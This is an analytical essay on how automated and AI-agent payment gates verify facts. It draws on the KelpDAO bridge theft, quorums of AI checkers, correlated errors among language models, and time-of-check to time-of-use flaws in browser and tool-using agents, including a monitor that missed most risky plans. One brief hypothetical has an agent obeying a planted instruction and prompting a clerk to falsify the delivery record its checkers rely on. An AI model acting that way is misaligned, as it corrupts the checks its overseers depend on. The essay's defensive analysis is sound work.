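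Even that separation depends on how people write the policy. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent wants to prescribe a drug. One oracle reports both whether the drug interacts badly with the patient's other medicines and whether it is a controlled substance. The policy requires the prescriber to hold the specific authorisation for that class of drug only if the drug is controlled. If the oracle wrongly reports that an opioid is not a controlled substance, the policy still requires a valid licence but drops the authorisation requirement, even though a different oracle checks the authorisation.

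Much stronger cryptography also cannot tell whether inputs are true. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent on a test network of the Solana blockchain. The agent uses a small neural network with 416 weights, all calculated from the agent's private key. At every step, the blockchain checks a proof that the neural network is still the original one. In one test, the chain rejected a substituted neural network. The agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step.

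The agent's input is five numbers that describe its environment. In an extension of the design, a designated oracle signs these numbers at each step. A proof shows that the signature is valid and belongs to that step, and the blockchain checks that the key is the one registered when the agent was created. An observer can thus be confident about which network acted and which key signed its input. But whoever holds that key can still sign false numbers, and the agent will react to them. Suzuki lists trust in the oracle among the things the construction does not cover.

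### The KelpDAO theft

On 18 April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about 292 million dollars from a system in which the gate worked correctly and the oracle's signature was genuine. No AI agent was involved, and ordinary programs did all the checking and paying, which makes it easier to see what failed.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether, Ethereum's currency, that its holders have deposited to earn a return. A bridge lets them move rsETH between blockchains. When a holder gives up tokens on another chain, a contract on Ethereum releases the same number from a reserve. Because contracts on Ethereum cannot read the other chain, the bridge used a messaging system called LayerZero, in which verifiers read that chain and sign attestations about what happened there. The owner of each application decides how many verifiers must agree. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, operated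 by LayerZero Labs, the company that develops the system. This verifier was the oracle, the contracts that checked its attestation were the gate, and the contract that held the reserve was the actuator.

The verifier could not read the other chain directly either, so it queried servers that keep a copy of that blockchain. According to an incident report that LayerZero Labs (2026) published with help from two security firms it had hired, the attackers tricked one of the company's developers into installing malicious software in March. They used the developer's access to corrupt two of the company's own servers. On the day of the theft, they also flooded the outside servers with traffic until the verifier could reach only the two corrupted ones.

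Those servers reported that somebody had given up 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, explains that no such transaction existed. The verifier signed a statement attesting that it did, the gate accepted the signature, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH to the attackers. The corrupted servers returned correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero Labs' own monitoring tools. LayerZero wrote in its first account, the *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), that its verifier had "confirmed transactions that never in fact took place".

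LayerZero Labs later assessed five layers of protection:

| Layer | Its task | What happened on 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Required verifiers | Make sure that independent verifiers agree | Failed, because the bridge required only one |
| Waiting period | Wait until the source transaction is final | Had no effect, because the attackers invented a transaction that already looked final |
| Signing keys | Prevent anyone else from signing as the verifier | Held |
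| Protection of the data sources | Keep false data away from the verifier | Failed |
| Signature check on Ethereum | Accept only registered signers | Held |

Only the layers that establish origin and integrity worked. The attestation came from the registered verifier, and nobody altered it on the way. The waiting period was a check on truth, but it relied on the same corrupted servers. LayerZero Labs acknowledges that the design of its signing service assumed these servers would return accurate data.

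The thieves did not need a flaw in the contracts. LayerZero stated that its protocol "functioned exactly as intended", and OpenZeppelin found that every contract operated as designed. OpenZeppelin argues that a code audit would not have revealed the danger, because auditors do not usually examine how a customer has configured an outside service or what happens when that service receives bad data. OpenZeppelin sells continuous reviews of these matters, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but LayerZero Labs' own account of the failure supports it. Runtime Verification, another security company, adds that trust assumptions exist whether or not anybody writes them down. The kind of assurance case that Ciliberto and colleagues propose would have needed the line "the verifier's data sources are honest", with a name or a test beside it.

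People eventually stopped the theft by acting outside the normal process. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), the bridge released the tokens at 17:35 UTC, and the holders of KelpDAO's emergency keys paused its contracts 46 minutes later. Attempts at 18:26 and 18:28 to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million, failed.

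By then, according to OpenZeppelin, the attackers had deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about 190 million dollars' worth of ether against them. Aave faced between 123 and 230 million dollars in bad debt, although its contracts also worked as written and it had never consulted LayerZero's verifier. The false report still affected Aave because it accepted tokens that another gate had released on the basis of that report.

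### Who chose a single verifier?

LayerZero and KelpDAO agree that the bridge relied on one verifier but disagree about who was responsible for that. In its statement of 19 April, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO, saying KelpDAO had chosen the set-up despite advice to use several verifiers.

KelpDAO published a rebuttal in early May, which yyctrader summarises in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. KelpDAO said that the single-verifier set-up was LayerZero's documented default, and it published screenshots in which a LayerZero employee appears to approve it. It cited public data on 2,665 active applications, of which about 47 per cent required only one verifier and another 45 per cent required two. Unchained reports that, according to KelpDAO's memo, the two companies reviewed the set-up in eight meetings over about two and a half years. KelpDAO blamed the hack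 on a break-in at LayerZero Labs that the company's monitoring had missed.

LayerZero rejected the claim about defaults. A spokesperson said that the defaults on almost all routes used several verifiers, and that where a template listed only one, it pointed to a dummy that rejects every message until the developer chooses a real verifier (cryptonewz, 2026). According to the spokesperson, KelpDAO had first used several verifiers and then manually reduced them to one. LayerZero Labs repeated this in its incident report of 18 May, writing that the application's owner had changed the requirement from two verifiers to one.

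Between these two statements, LayerZero conceded part of KelpDAO's case. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The company had not monitored what its verifier was securing. The verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone, and it must get matching responses from several independent data sources.

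The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. KelpDAO may have lowered the number of required verifiers itself, as LayerZero maintains, while LayerZero knew and kept signing, as it has more or less admitted. OpenZeppelin, a third party, describes the single-verifier set-up as a common default that also appeared in reference materials, which favours KelpDAO on the narrower point. For gate design, it is more useful to note that each company could regard the danger as the other's responsibility. KelpDAO relied on LayerZero to run a sound verifier, LayerZero relied on KelpDAO to require enough verifiers, and the contracts enforced the resulting rule exactly.

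### What carries over to AI agents

The gate on Ethereum did not depend on who sent the message or why, so it would have treated a request from an AI agent the same way. In the invoice example, all four checkers read the delivery report from the same warehouse system, so all four would accept the same false entry, even if the agent behaved well.

Agents make the problem worse in some ways. They can submit requests faster than people can, so a false report may lead to many payments before anyone notices. In KelpDAO's 46 minutes, an agent could process many invoices. Agents can also affect what the oracles observe. The bridge had no influence over the servers that its verifier consulted, but an agent with access to email could misunderstand its task or follow a planted instruction and ask a warehouse clerk to mark a delivery as received.

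The case proves that a gate can approve an invented event even when every signature is valid, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence, and few companies' invoices would attract an attacker who spends six weeks preparing. But entering a false delivery in a warehouse system may take only a dishonest employee.

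### Can an AI model serve as the oracle?

*Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), the journal version of Caldarelli's review, collects the evidence for using AI to judge an oracle's inputs but argues that this cannot solve the underlying problem. The AI would replace a component that passes on whatever it receives. For example, a language model could read the delivery note, the carrier's tracking page and the supplier's emails, and refuse to report a delivery if they disagree.

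Some results are encouraging. Researchers at Chainlink, a large oracle provider, had GPT-4 settle questions from Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. The system searched the web, reasoned about the results and cited its sources. It settled up to 89 per cent of 1,660 test cases correctly and did best where official data existed, as with sports results. Other systems assess the sources of data rather than the events themselves. One prototype, which learned from experience which sources to trust, detected fraudulent data with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for a conventional oracle. It wrongly rejected good data in 4 per cent of cases, while an older oracle network did so in 12 per cent.

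In a design called C-LLM, several oracles ask separate language models the same question, and an algorithm combines the answers according to how similar their meanings are. This improved accuracy by up to 17.7 per cent, even when nearly 40 per cent of the oracles were malicious or unreliable.

An error rate of 11 per cent, or about 180 wrong answers in the Polymarket test, would be far too high for automatic payments. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. The evidence in the review comes from prototypes, simulations and pilot projects up to mid-2025, so its figures are a poor guide to what AI oracles can do today. Caldarelli's main objections, however, do not depend on the error rate.

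A model's conclusions are only as good as the information it receives. It can flag an odd price or two documents that disagree, but it cannot independently establish that a document is true. If its sources are consistent but false, it will produce a well-argued false answer. For example, a supplier seeking payment for goods it never sent could submit a convincing AI-generated photograph of the delivery.

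Language models also fit awkwardly into a system that requires exact agreement, because the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. Operators can reduce this randomness, but Caldarelli warns that doing so may make the answers worse. Several models are also less independent than several witnesses would be, because they may have learned from much of the same text and share the same weaknesses. When information is missing, they may all invent the same thing. An attacker can also write text to mislead them. Most models are too large to run on a blockchain, so some other oracle has to deliver their answers.

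Caldarelli concludes that AI can reduce the oracle problem but cannot solve it. He argues that AI adds a layer to the system without removing any of the existing ones, so users must trust the model as well as the sources and whoever delivers the data.

The argument is sound, but no oracle meets its standard. Human inspectors can also make mistakes or fall for forged documents, and companies pay invoices on their word every day. For a particular gate, the practical question is whether a model makes fewer serious errors than the oracle it would replace. Caldarelli suggests comparing AI oracles with older systems in which people settle disputes. He expects the human-based systems to do better, because AI oracles ultimately rely on facts that people have checked, but he says experiments might prove him wrong.

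If a highly capable model had replaced the verifier in the KelpDAO theft and consulted the same two corrupted servers, both would have reported a transaction that looked complete and final. A cautious model might have treated the sudden loss of the outside servers, or a single transfer of about 18 per cent of all rsETH in circulation, as a warning sign and delayed its signature, which would have helped. But it would have needed an honest server to find out that the transaction was fictitious, and with one available, a simple program that compares two answers would also have raised the alarm. LayerZero Labs is now developing a comparison of this kind.

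The parties to a contract can also avoid the question of truth by agreeing in advance to accept a language model's verdict, as they do for hotels in the travel contract. The record then contains, with certainty, what the model concluded. This is sensible for matters of taste, where the parties mainly need a decision that neither of them controls. It works less well for a delivery, because a company that has to accept a wrong verdict still doesn't have the goods.

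### Could a system make false reports unprofitable?

Some designs give the reporter a reason to be honest instead of checking the report. Supra, which develops AI oracles, requires the operator of each one to lock up a deposit. The operator earns fees for accurate answers and loses some or all of the deposit for false ones. When the AI systems cannot agree, the question can go to people. Even with a deposit, somebody still has to find out which answers were false before the system can penalize an operator.

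*The Airgap Problem in DeFi*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, takes the idea much further. It accepts that a blockchain can never observe the outside world, but proposes to make this irrelevant by designing the blockchain so that hidden behaviour outside it is never profitable. The six proposed mechanisms include having participants commit to their intentions before seeing anyone else's, granting reputation only for long participation so that nobody can buy it, and tracing and recovering stolen funds. The post argues that if lying is never profitable, people's own reports can be relied on as much as a proof.

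The post outlines a research programme and does not test the complete system. It also covers only attackers who act for profit, but someone might falsify a report out of malice or for political reasons. Recovering stolen funds raises the original problem again, because the system must first verify that a theft took place. For a bridge, that means verifying that a transaction on another blockchain never happened.

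Another weakness of incentives is that they are meant to deter lying, but LayerZero Labs, which operated KelpDAO's verifier, did not lie. It already had good reason to want a correct attestation. According to The Block, KelpDAO and another large customer announced after the theft that they were leaving, and LayerZero gave 5,000 ether to the recovery effort and lent another 5,000. A large deposit might have led the company to protect its servers better before the attack, but it would not have helped the verifier recognise a false answer once the attackers controlled those servers.

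## Do more checkers make a decision safer?

KelpDAO's bridge depended on a single verifier. The obvious remedy is to require several, which protects a gate if one breaks down, gives false results or is compromised by an attacker. But extra checkers add less protection when they fail together, which often happens if they use the same report or were trained on the same text.

### Four participants to survive one fault

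Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a single decision even if some of them behave arbitrarily, including by stopping, making mistakes or lying. A liar is harder to handle than a silent member because it can tell different members different things. Suppose three checkers decide which account should receive the 40,000 euros, and any two signatures approve a payment. A and B are honest but have received different versions of the invoice, and each signs its own version. C is corrupt and signs both. Each version now has two signatures, so the company has approved two conflicting payments.

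To see how many participants prevent this, let *n* be the size of the group, *f* the number of faulty members it should survive, and *q* the quorum. The faulty members may never answer, so the others must be able to decide alone, which requires *q* ≤ *n* − *f*. Any two quorums must also share an honest member, who will not sign two conflicting decisions. Two groups of *q* members overlap in at least 2*q* − *n* of them, and up to *f* of those may be faulty, so the overlap must be at least *f* + 1. Together the two conditions give

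$$2(n-f)-n \;\geq\; 2q-n \;\geq\; f+1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 3f+1$$

The smallest group that works has 3*f* + 1 members and a quorum of 2*f* + 1, and any two of its quorums share at least *f* + 1 members. For one fault, that means four members and a quorum of three. Any two quorums then share at least two members, at most one of whom is faulty. The invoice gate has these numbers, with four checkers and three required signatures.

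Castro and Liskov published the best-known protocol of this kind, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, in 1999. A leader proposes a decision, the members tell each other which proposal they received, and they commit once enough of them have confirmed the same one. If the leader fails or sends conflicting proposals, the group replaces it and tries again. The protocol ensures that no two honest members commit to different decisions. Castro and Liskov designed it for computers that run the same program on the same data, so an honest machine's output is right by definition. An AI checker can be honest and still misread an invoice, so *f* has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

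### A quorum of AI models

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to run AI systems in this way. Instead of trying to make one model safe, an operator runs 3*f* + 1 of them side by side. Every model receives the same input and proposes an action, and the system acts only when a quorum agrees. The models run in isolation, so a corrupt one can influence the outcome only through its vote. A supervisor can restart a model that the others keep outvoting.

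deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four judge an object on the road to be a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. That is the right result if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the vote has overridden the only module that was correct. They discuss this trade-off and suggest a stricter threshold for sensitive actions, up to unanimity, although a single faulty module can then block any action that requires a unanimous vote.

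The quorum, or number of approvals required, also has to grow with the number of modules. With five modules, one of which may be faulty, the suggested threshold for an action is three or four approvals. Only four is enough to rule out conflicting decisions, because two groups of three may have just one module in common, and that module may be the faulty one.

The arithmetic assumes that no more than *f* modules fail at once, and a design flaw that all of them share breaks that assumption. deVadoss and Artzt therefore propose using modules with different model designs, training data, hardware and suppliers, and, in the car, different sensors, so that a blinded camera does not disable every module. The Space Shuttle had a similar safeguard, with four flight computers running identical software and a fifth running a program that other people had written independently. deVadoss and Artzt concede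 that modules with a common bias could still "consistently agree on a bad decision". They give no experimental results, so their proposal does not show how much diversity an operator can get in practice.

A more fundamental limit is that all modules must decide on the same input. Otherwise, honest modules could disagree because they saw different things, and the system could no longer treat a module that disagrees as faulty. But whatever supplies the shared input becomes an oracle that the modules cannot check by voting. Separate sensors relax the requirement but lead to more disagreement among honest modules.

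### The invoice with a shared delivery report

Suppose that each of the four checkers wrongly approves 5 per cent of the payments it should refuse, and that their mistakes are independent. The gate lets a bad payment through if exactly three of them err, which can happen in four ways, or if all four do:

$$4 \times 0.05^3 \times 0.95 + 0.05^4 \approx 0.00048$$

Voting cuts the error rate by a factor of a hundred, to about 0.05 per cent, or roughly one bad payment in 2,000.

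Now suppose that the delivery report is false in 1 per cent of these cases, and that all four checkers believe it. The vote can help only in the remaining 99 per cent:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00048 \approx 0.0105$$

The gate now approves about 1.05 per cent of bad payments, nearly always because of the shared report. Adding checkers would barely lower that rate. With seven checkers and a quorum of five, enough to tolerate two faults, independent mistakes would lead the gate to approve only 0.0006 per cent of bad payments, but the shared report would keep the total at 1.00 per cent.

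Adding a second source reduces the risk much more. If the carrier also reports each delivery, is wrong just as often, and errs independently of the warehouse, both reports are false in only 0.01 per cent of cases. If the checkers refuse whenever the two reports disagree, the total falls to about 0.06 per cent. But the reports may not be independent. If the driver and the warehouse clerk both scan the label on the same empty box, both reports contain the same mistake. The same problem arises when several human signers all read a payment from one falsified screen.

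*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible solvers become reliable, states when a shared influence keeps a majority vote from converging on the truth. If the influence only adds noise and leaves each voter more likely to be right than wrong, the vote still converges as voters are added. If it sometimes makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, the error rate has a floor that adding voters cannot lower. A convincing false delivery report has this second effect.

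### Do separately built checkers fail separately?

Software engineers asked this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a voter selects the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

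Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened in only about 126. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Using two universities did not help, since the shared faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both.

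In the experiment, at most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all one million cases. The result is therefore weaker evidence against voting than it is often taken to be. Knight and Leveson conclude only that such a system may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Nobody could afford 27 versions of serious software in 1986. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made additional versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with them again.

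Language models can supply additional checkers at low cost, but they may not err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models agreed on 60 per cent of their joint errors, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, they agreed on 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

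Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that buys its checkers from two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

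Work from 2026 expresses the loss as an effective number of independent voters. If *n* voters have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However large *n* becomes, the result never exceeds 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent models would be expected to do so on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The difficulty of the items accounted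 for little of the shortfall, and more sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11 per cent of it.

Newer and stronger models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, these three models from three companies count as 1.4 independent checkers.

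In a simple model of how such a correlation could affect the invoice gate, each checker again wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad payments. All four copy a common verdict in 56 per cent of cases and decide independently in the rest, so the correlation between any two is 0.56. The gate then approves 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 2.8 per cent of bad payments, nearly 60 times the figure for independent checkers, even if every delivery report is true. This result is only a rough guide, because real errors overlap less neatly and choosing between responses is a different task from checking invoices.

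Choosing models for diversity can make their errors more independent without making the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share few errors. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, mostly because the weaker models made additional mistakes. The mixed panel's majority was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the three strong models on their own reached 93.3 per cent. A majority vote can even do worse than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

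The test closest to an oracle's work is in Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), where three models received identical search results and settled 1,189 questions about past events. Voting weighted by confidence was 83.4 per cent accurate, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best single model. When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The same problem could also affect *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025), a design from the vendor Supra Research in which a committee of AI agents deliberates and then signs its answer by quorum. That design relies on the agents' different roles and data sources to guard against shared failures.

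Kota did find a good use for the panel. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. The panel could settle those questions and send the others to people. That would still leave about a dozen wrong answers on which all three models confidently agreed, which matters for payments. The three models were small or old by late 2026 and current ones would probably score higher, but the studies by Kim and Hossain give no reason to expect the errors of current models to be more independent.

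### What a median guarantees

Oracle networks that report prices face a slightly different task, since honest reporters will give different numbers. These networks usually sort the reports and take the median, the middle value. Suppose 21 reporters give the price of a tonne of wheat. Eleven honest ones report between 199 and 201 euros, and ten corrupt ones report 2,000. The median is the eleventh value from the bottom, which is at most 201 euros, while the average would be about 1,057.

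If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 reports are corrupt, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. Counting the median itself, at least *f* + 1 reports are no higher than the median and at least *f* + 1 are no lower. Since at most *f* are corrupt, each group contains an honest report. A network that cannot wait for silent reporters needs 3*f* + 1 reporters in total, because *f* may stay silent and *f* of the remaining 2*f* + 1 may lie.

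The median is guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest reports, but it can still be wrong. If the eleven honest reporters all read the same exchange, and somebody has manipulated its price, the median will be the manipulated price. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the goods arrived, the median is the majority answer and has all the weaknesses of a vote.

### How much does it cost to corrupt a majority?

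In the wheat example, anyone who controls 11 reporters can set the median at will. Many networks therefore require each reporter to post a forfeitable deposit, or bond. If every bond is 100,000 euros, a briber has to pay 11 reporters a total of 1.1 million euros to cover their losses. That makes it unprofitable to fake the delivery that triggers a payment of 40,000 euros, but not one that triggers a payment of 5 million. To make the larger fraud unprofitable, each bond would have to exceed about 455,000 euros.

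The comparison has to include everything a false report can release. If the same report triggers 30 payments of 40,000 euros each, a thief could take 1.2 million euros, and the bonds no longer cover that amount. Bonds also don't deter a thief who breaks into computers instead of bribing anyone, as KelpDAO's thief did.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that in many systems the vote determines which reports count as false. A corrupt majority therefore keeps its deposits, and the honest minority may lose some of its own. Such systems rely on a more indirect deterrent, which is that voters expect a scandal to reduce the value of their tokens. That loss has no fixed relation to what an attacker could gain from a single decision.

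### The Ukraine minerals market

A dispute on the betting site Polymarket in March 2025 tested token voting. Customers had traded about $7 million worth of contracts on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Polymarket settles many such questions through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. According to Kota, about 1.5 per cent of proposals are disputed. If a dispute persists, people who hold UMA's token vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes.

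According to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed the answer "Yes". Others challenged the proposal, so the safeguard worked up to that point. But the settlement process still accepted "Yes", and the contracts paid out on that answer. Anyone could have checked the public evidence, so unlike in the case of a false delivery report, the voters did not need better information to reach the right answer.

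The voters may have reached the wrong result without being bribed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains how. Voters who end up in the minority lose money, so each tries to predict what the others will choose. Usually the truth is the obvious choice, but if large token holders visibly back a wrong answer early on, smaller ones may follow them to avoid a penalty. At the time of the survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes, and the top 13 held more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a decision. If a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

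The voters may also have bet on the outcome. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. Such a voter can stand to win more from the bet than they would lose for a wrong vote, and counting the voters would not reveal this conflict of interest.

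Concentrated voting power was still a problem in 2026, with much more money involved. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on a market that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced only an interim agreement. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power. The difficulty was the contract's wording, and even a large panel of disinterested voters could only have chosen an interpretation of it.

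Liu and colleagues propose two repairs to token voting. Before each vote, their protocol estimates how much someone could gain from a wrong result, and it accepts the question only if voters have put enough at stake to make manipulation unprofitable. After the vote, anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes behind an incorrect result and compensate the losers. In simulations with past Polymarket data, rewards of about 120 dollars or less attracted enough voters for 99 per cent of the accepted questions under the baseline assumptions. The appeal adds an outside check that a final vote lacks, but the decision then depends on the reviewer, who would confirm the voters' mistake after looking only at the same false delivery report.

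## What can change between the check and the action?

A payment can be wrong even if every report was true and every checker was right. Suppose the warehouse signs a correct delivery report for the 40,000-euro invoice at ten o'clock, and the checkers approve the payment at noon. At two, the company sends the goods back as defective. At three, the payment service instructs the bank to pay for goods the company no longer has.

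A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still holds.

### The file-access race

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition of TOCTOU from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger on race conditions in file access. A race condition is a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

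In the classic case, a program runs with administrator rights and writes to files on behalf of ordinary users. It first checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name. If so, it opens the file with that name and writes to it. But the operating system looks up the name again each time, so between the two lookups the user can make the name point to a different file, such as a protected system file. The program then uses its administrator rights to change a file that the user could not have opened.

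*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways operating systems reduce this risk. A program can obtain a fixed reference to the file itself and do everything else through that reference, so that renaming has no effect. The system can also offer a single operation that both checks and acts, and is atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through it.

Cryptographic gates already use something like a fixed reference, because the checkers sign the hash of the payment order. But the hash fixes only the content of the order, such as the amount and the account number. The goods could still leave the warehouse between the check and the payment.

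### How much wider is the gap for an agent?

A conventional program usually acts within a fraction of a second of its check. A language model must read and reason about the result of one tool call before making the next, which took 5 to 15 seconds per step in experiments by Jiang and colleagues. A gate adds the time needed to collect attestations and signatures, and a human signer may not answer until the next day.

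Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of TOCTOU in language-model agents. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work, and kept the 66 realistic tasks that require at least two tool calls. They examined each task's correct sequence of calls by hand. In 56 of the 66, an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. These are possible vulnerabilities, and the count does not measure how often anyone could exploit them.

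The study tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor was designed to halt the agent before it completed any pair of tools that GPT-4o judged risky in sequence. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences, but only 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the monitor relying only on the tools' descriptions, whereas their own labelling also considered the user's request.

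The third defence, tool fusing, worked better. It combines two calls into one, so that ordinary software runs the action after the check without waiting for the model. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But the model can no longer consider the result of the check before the action runs. Fusing therefore suits conditions that a programmer can write down, such as "pay if the status is delivered", but not those that require the model's judgement.

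With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which is too small to be strong evidence that the defences work. The 12 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the hand labels, since 55 of the 66 plans were labelled vulnerable. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight. If so, the monitor missed most of the vulnerable runs both with and without the defences.

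A current model would probably recognise more of the risky pairs than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But it would still need time to reason, and the longer it reasons, the longer the gap between the check and the action.

### Web pages that change while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues studied agents that operate a web browser. They tested ten popular open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, looking for three kinds of change:

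- **Interface changes**, such as a subscription box that appears over the link the agent is about to click.
- **Data changes**, such as a ticket price that rises from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent, which has instructions to pay at most 600, has decided to buy.
- **Expiring states**, such as a one-time password that lapses before the agent submits it.

All ten agents failed every test of data changes and expiring states. Seven also failed every test of interface changes. The three that passed identify a button by its place in the page's underlying structure, while the others click a position on the screen. An agent that uses the page's structure either clicks the right button or gets an error. This fix works like using a fixed reference to a file and has the same limit, because the right button can still confirm a purchase at the wrong price.

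The study defines the flaw formally. Let *s_c* be the state of the page at the check and *s_u* its state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A vulnerability occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

A change to the page is harmless unless it changes what the action refers to. A new advertisement in the margin, for example, is harmless because the action still refers to the same thing.

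As a defence, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page while the agent was planning. Immediately before the action, their software checks this record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this defence to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case triggered the flaw without the defence, and none did with it. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference, because the agent still acted on what it had seen earlier.

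The result measures how well the software prevents errors, which is easier than completing the task. Cancelling is the right response when a ticket has become too expensive, but it doesn't log in a user whose password has expired. The software also cannot reliably tell important changes from harmless ones, so a busy page can cause needless interruptions. It monitors only the page, so if the seller has raised the price on its own computers and the page still shows the old one, the software records no change.

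### How likely is a change?

For changes that happen by chance, the risk depends on the length of the gap. Suppose returns and corrections alter a delivery record at random, on average once in 30 days. If changes are independent of each other and equally likely at any time, the probability of at least one change within a gap of length *g* is

$$P = 1 - e^{-g/T}$$

where *T* is the average time between changes, here 30 days. Five minutes is 1/8,640 of 30 days, so the probability is about 0.012 per cent. For a gap of one day it is 1 − e^(−1/30), or about 3.3 per cent, and for three days about 9.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 payments, a five-minute gap would affect about one and a one-day gap about 330.

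The gap starts when the reported fact was last known to be true, which may be well before the gate reads the report. If the warehouse takes a day to enter returns in its system, a five-minute-old report describes the goods as they were a day earlier. The gap is the reporting lag plus the time since the report, and the risk remains about 3.3 per cent however quickly the gate works.

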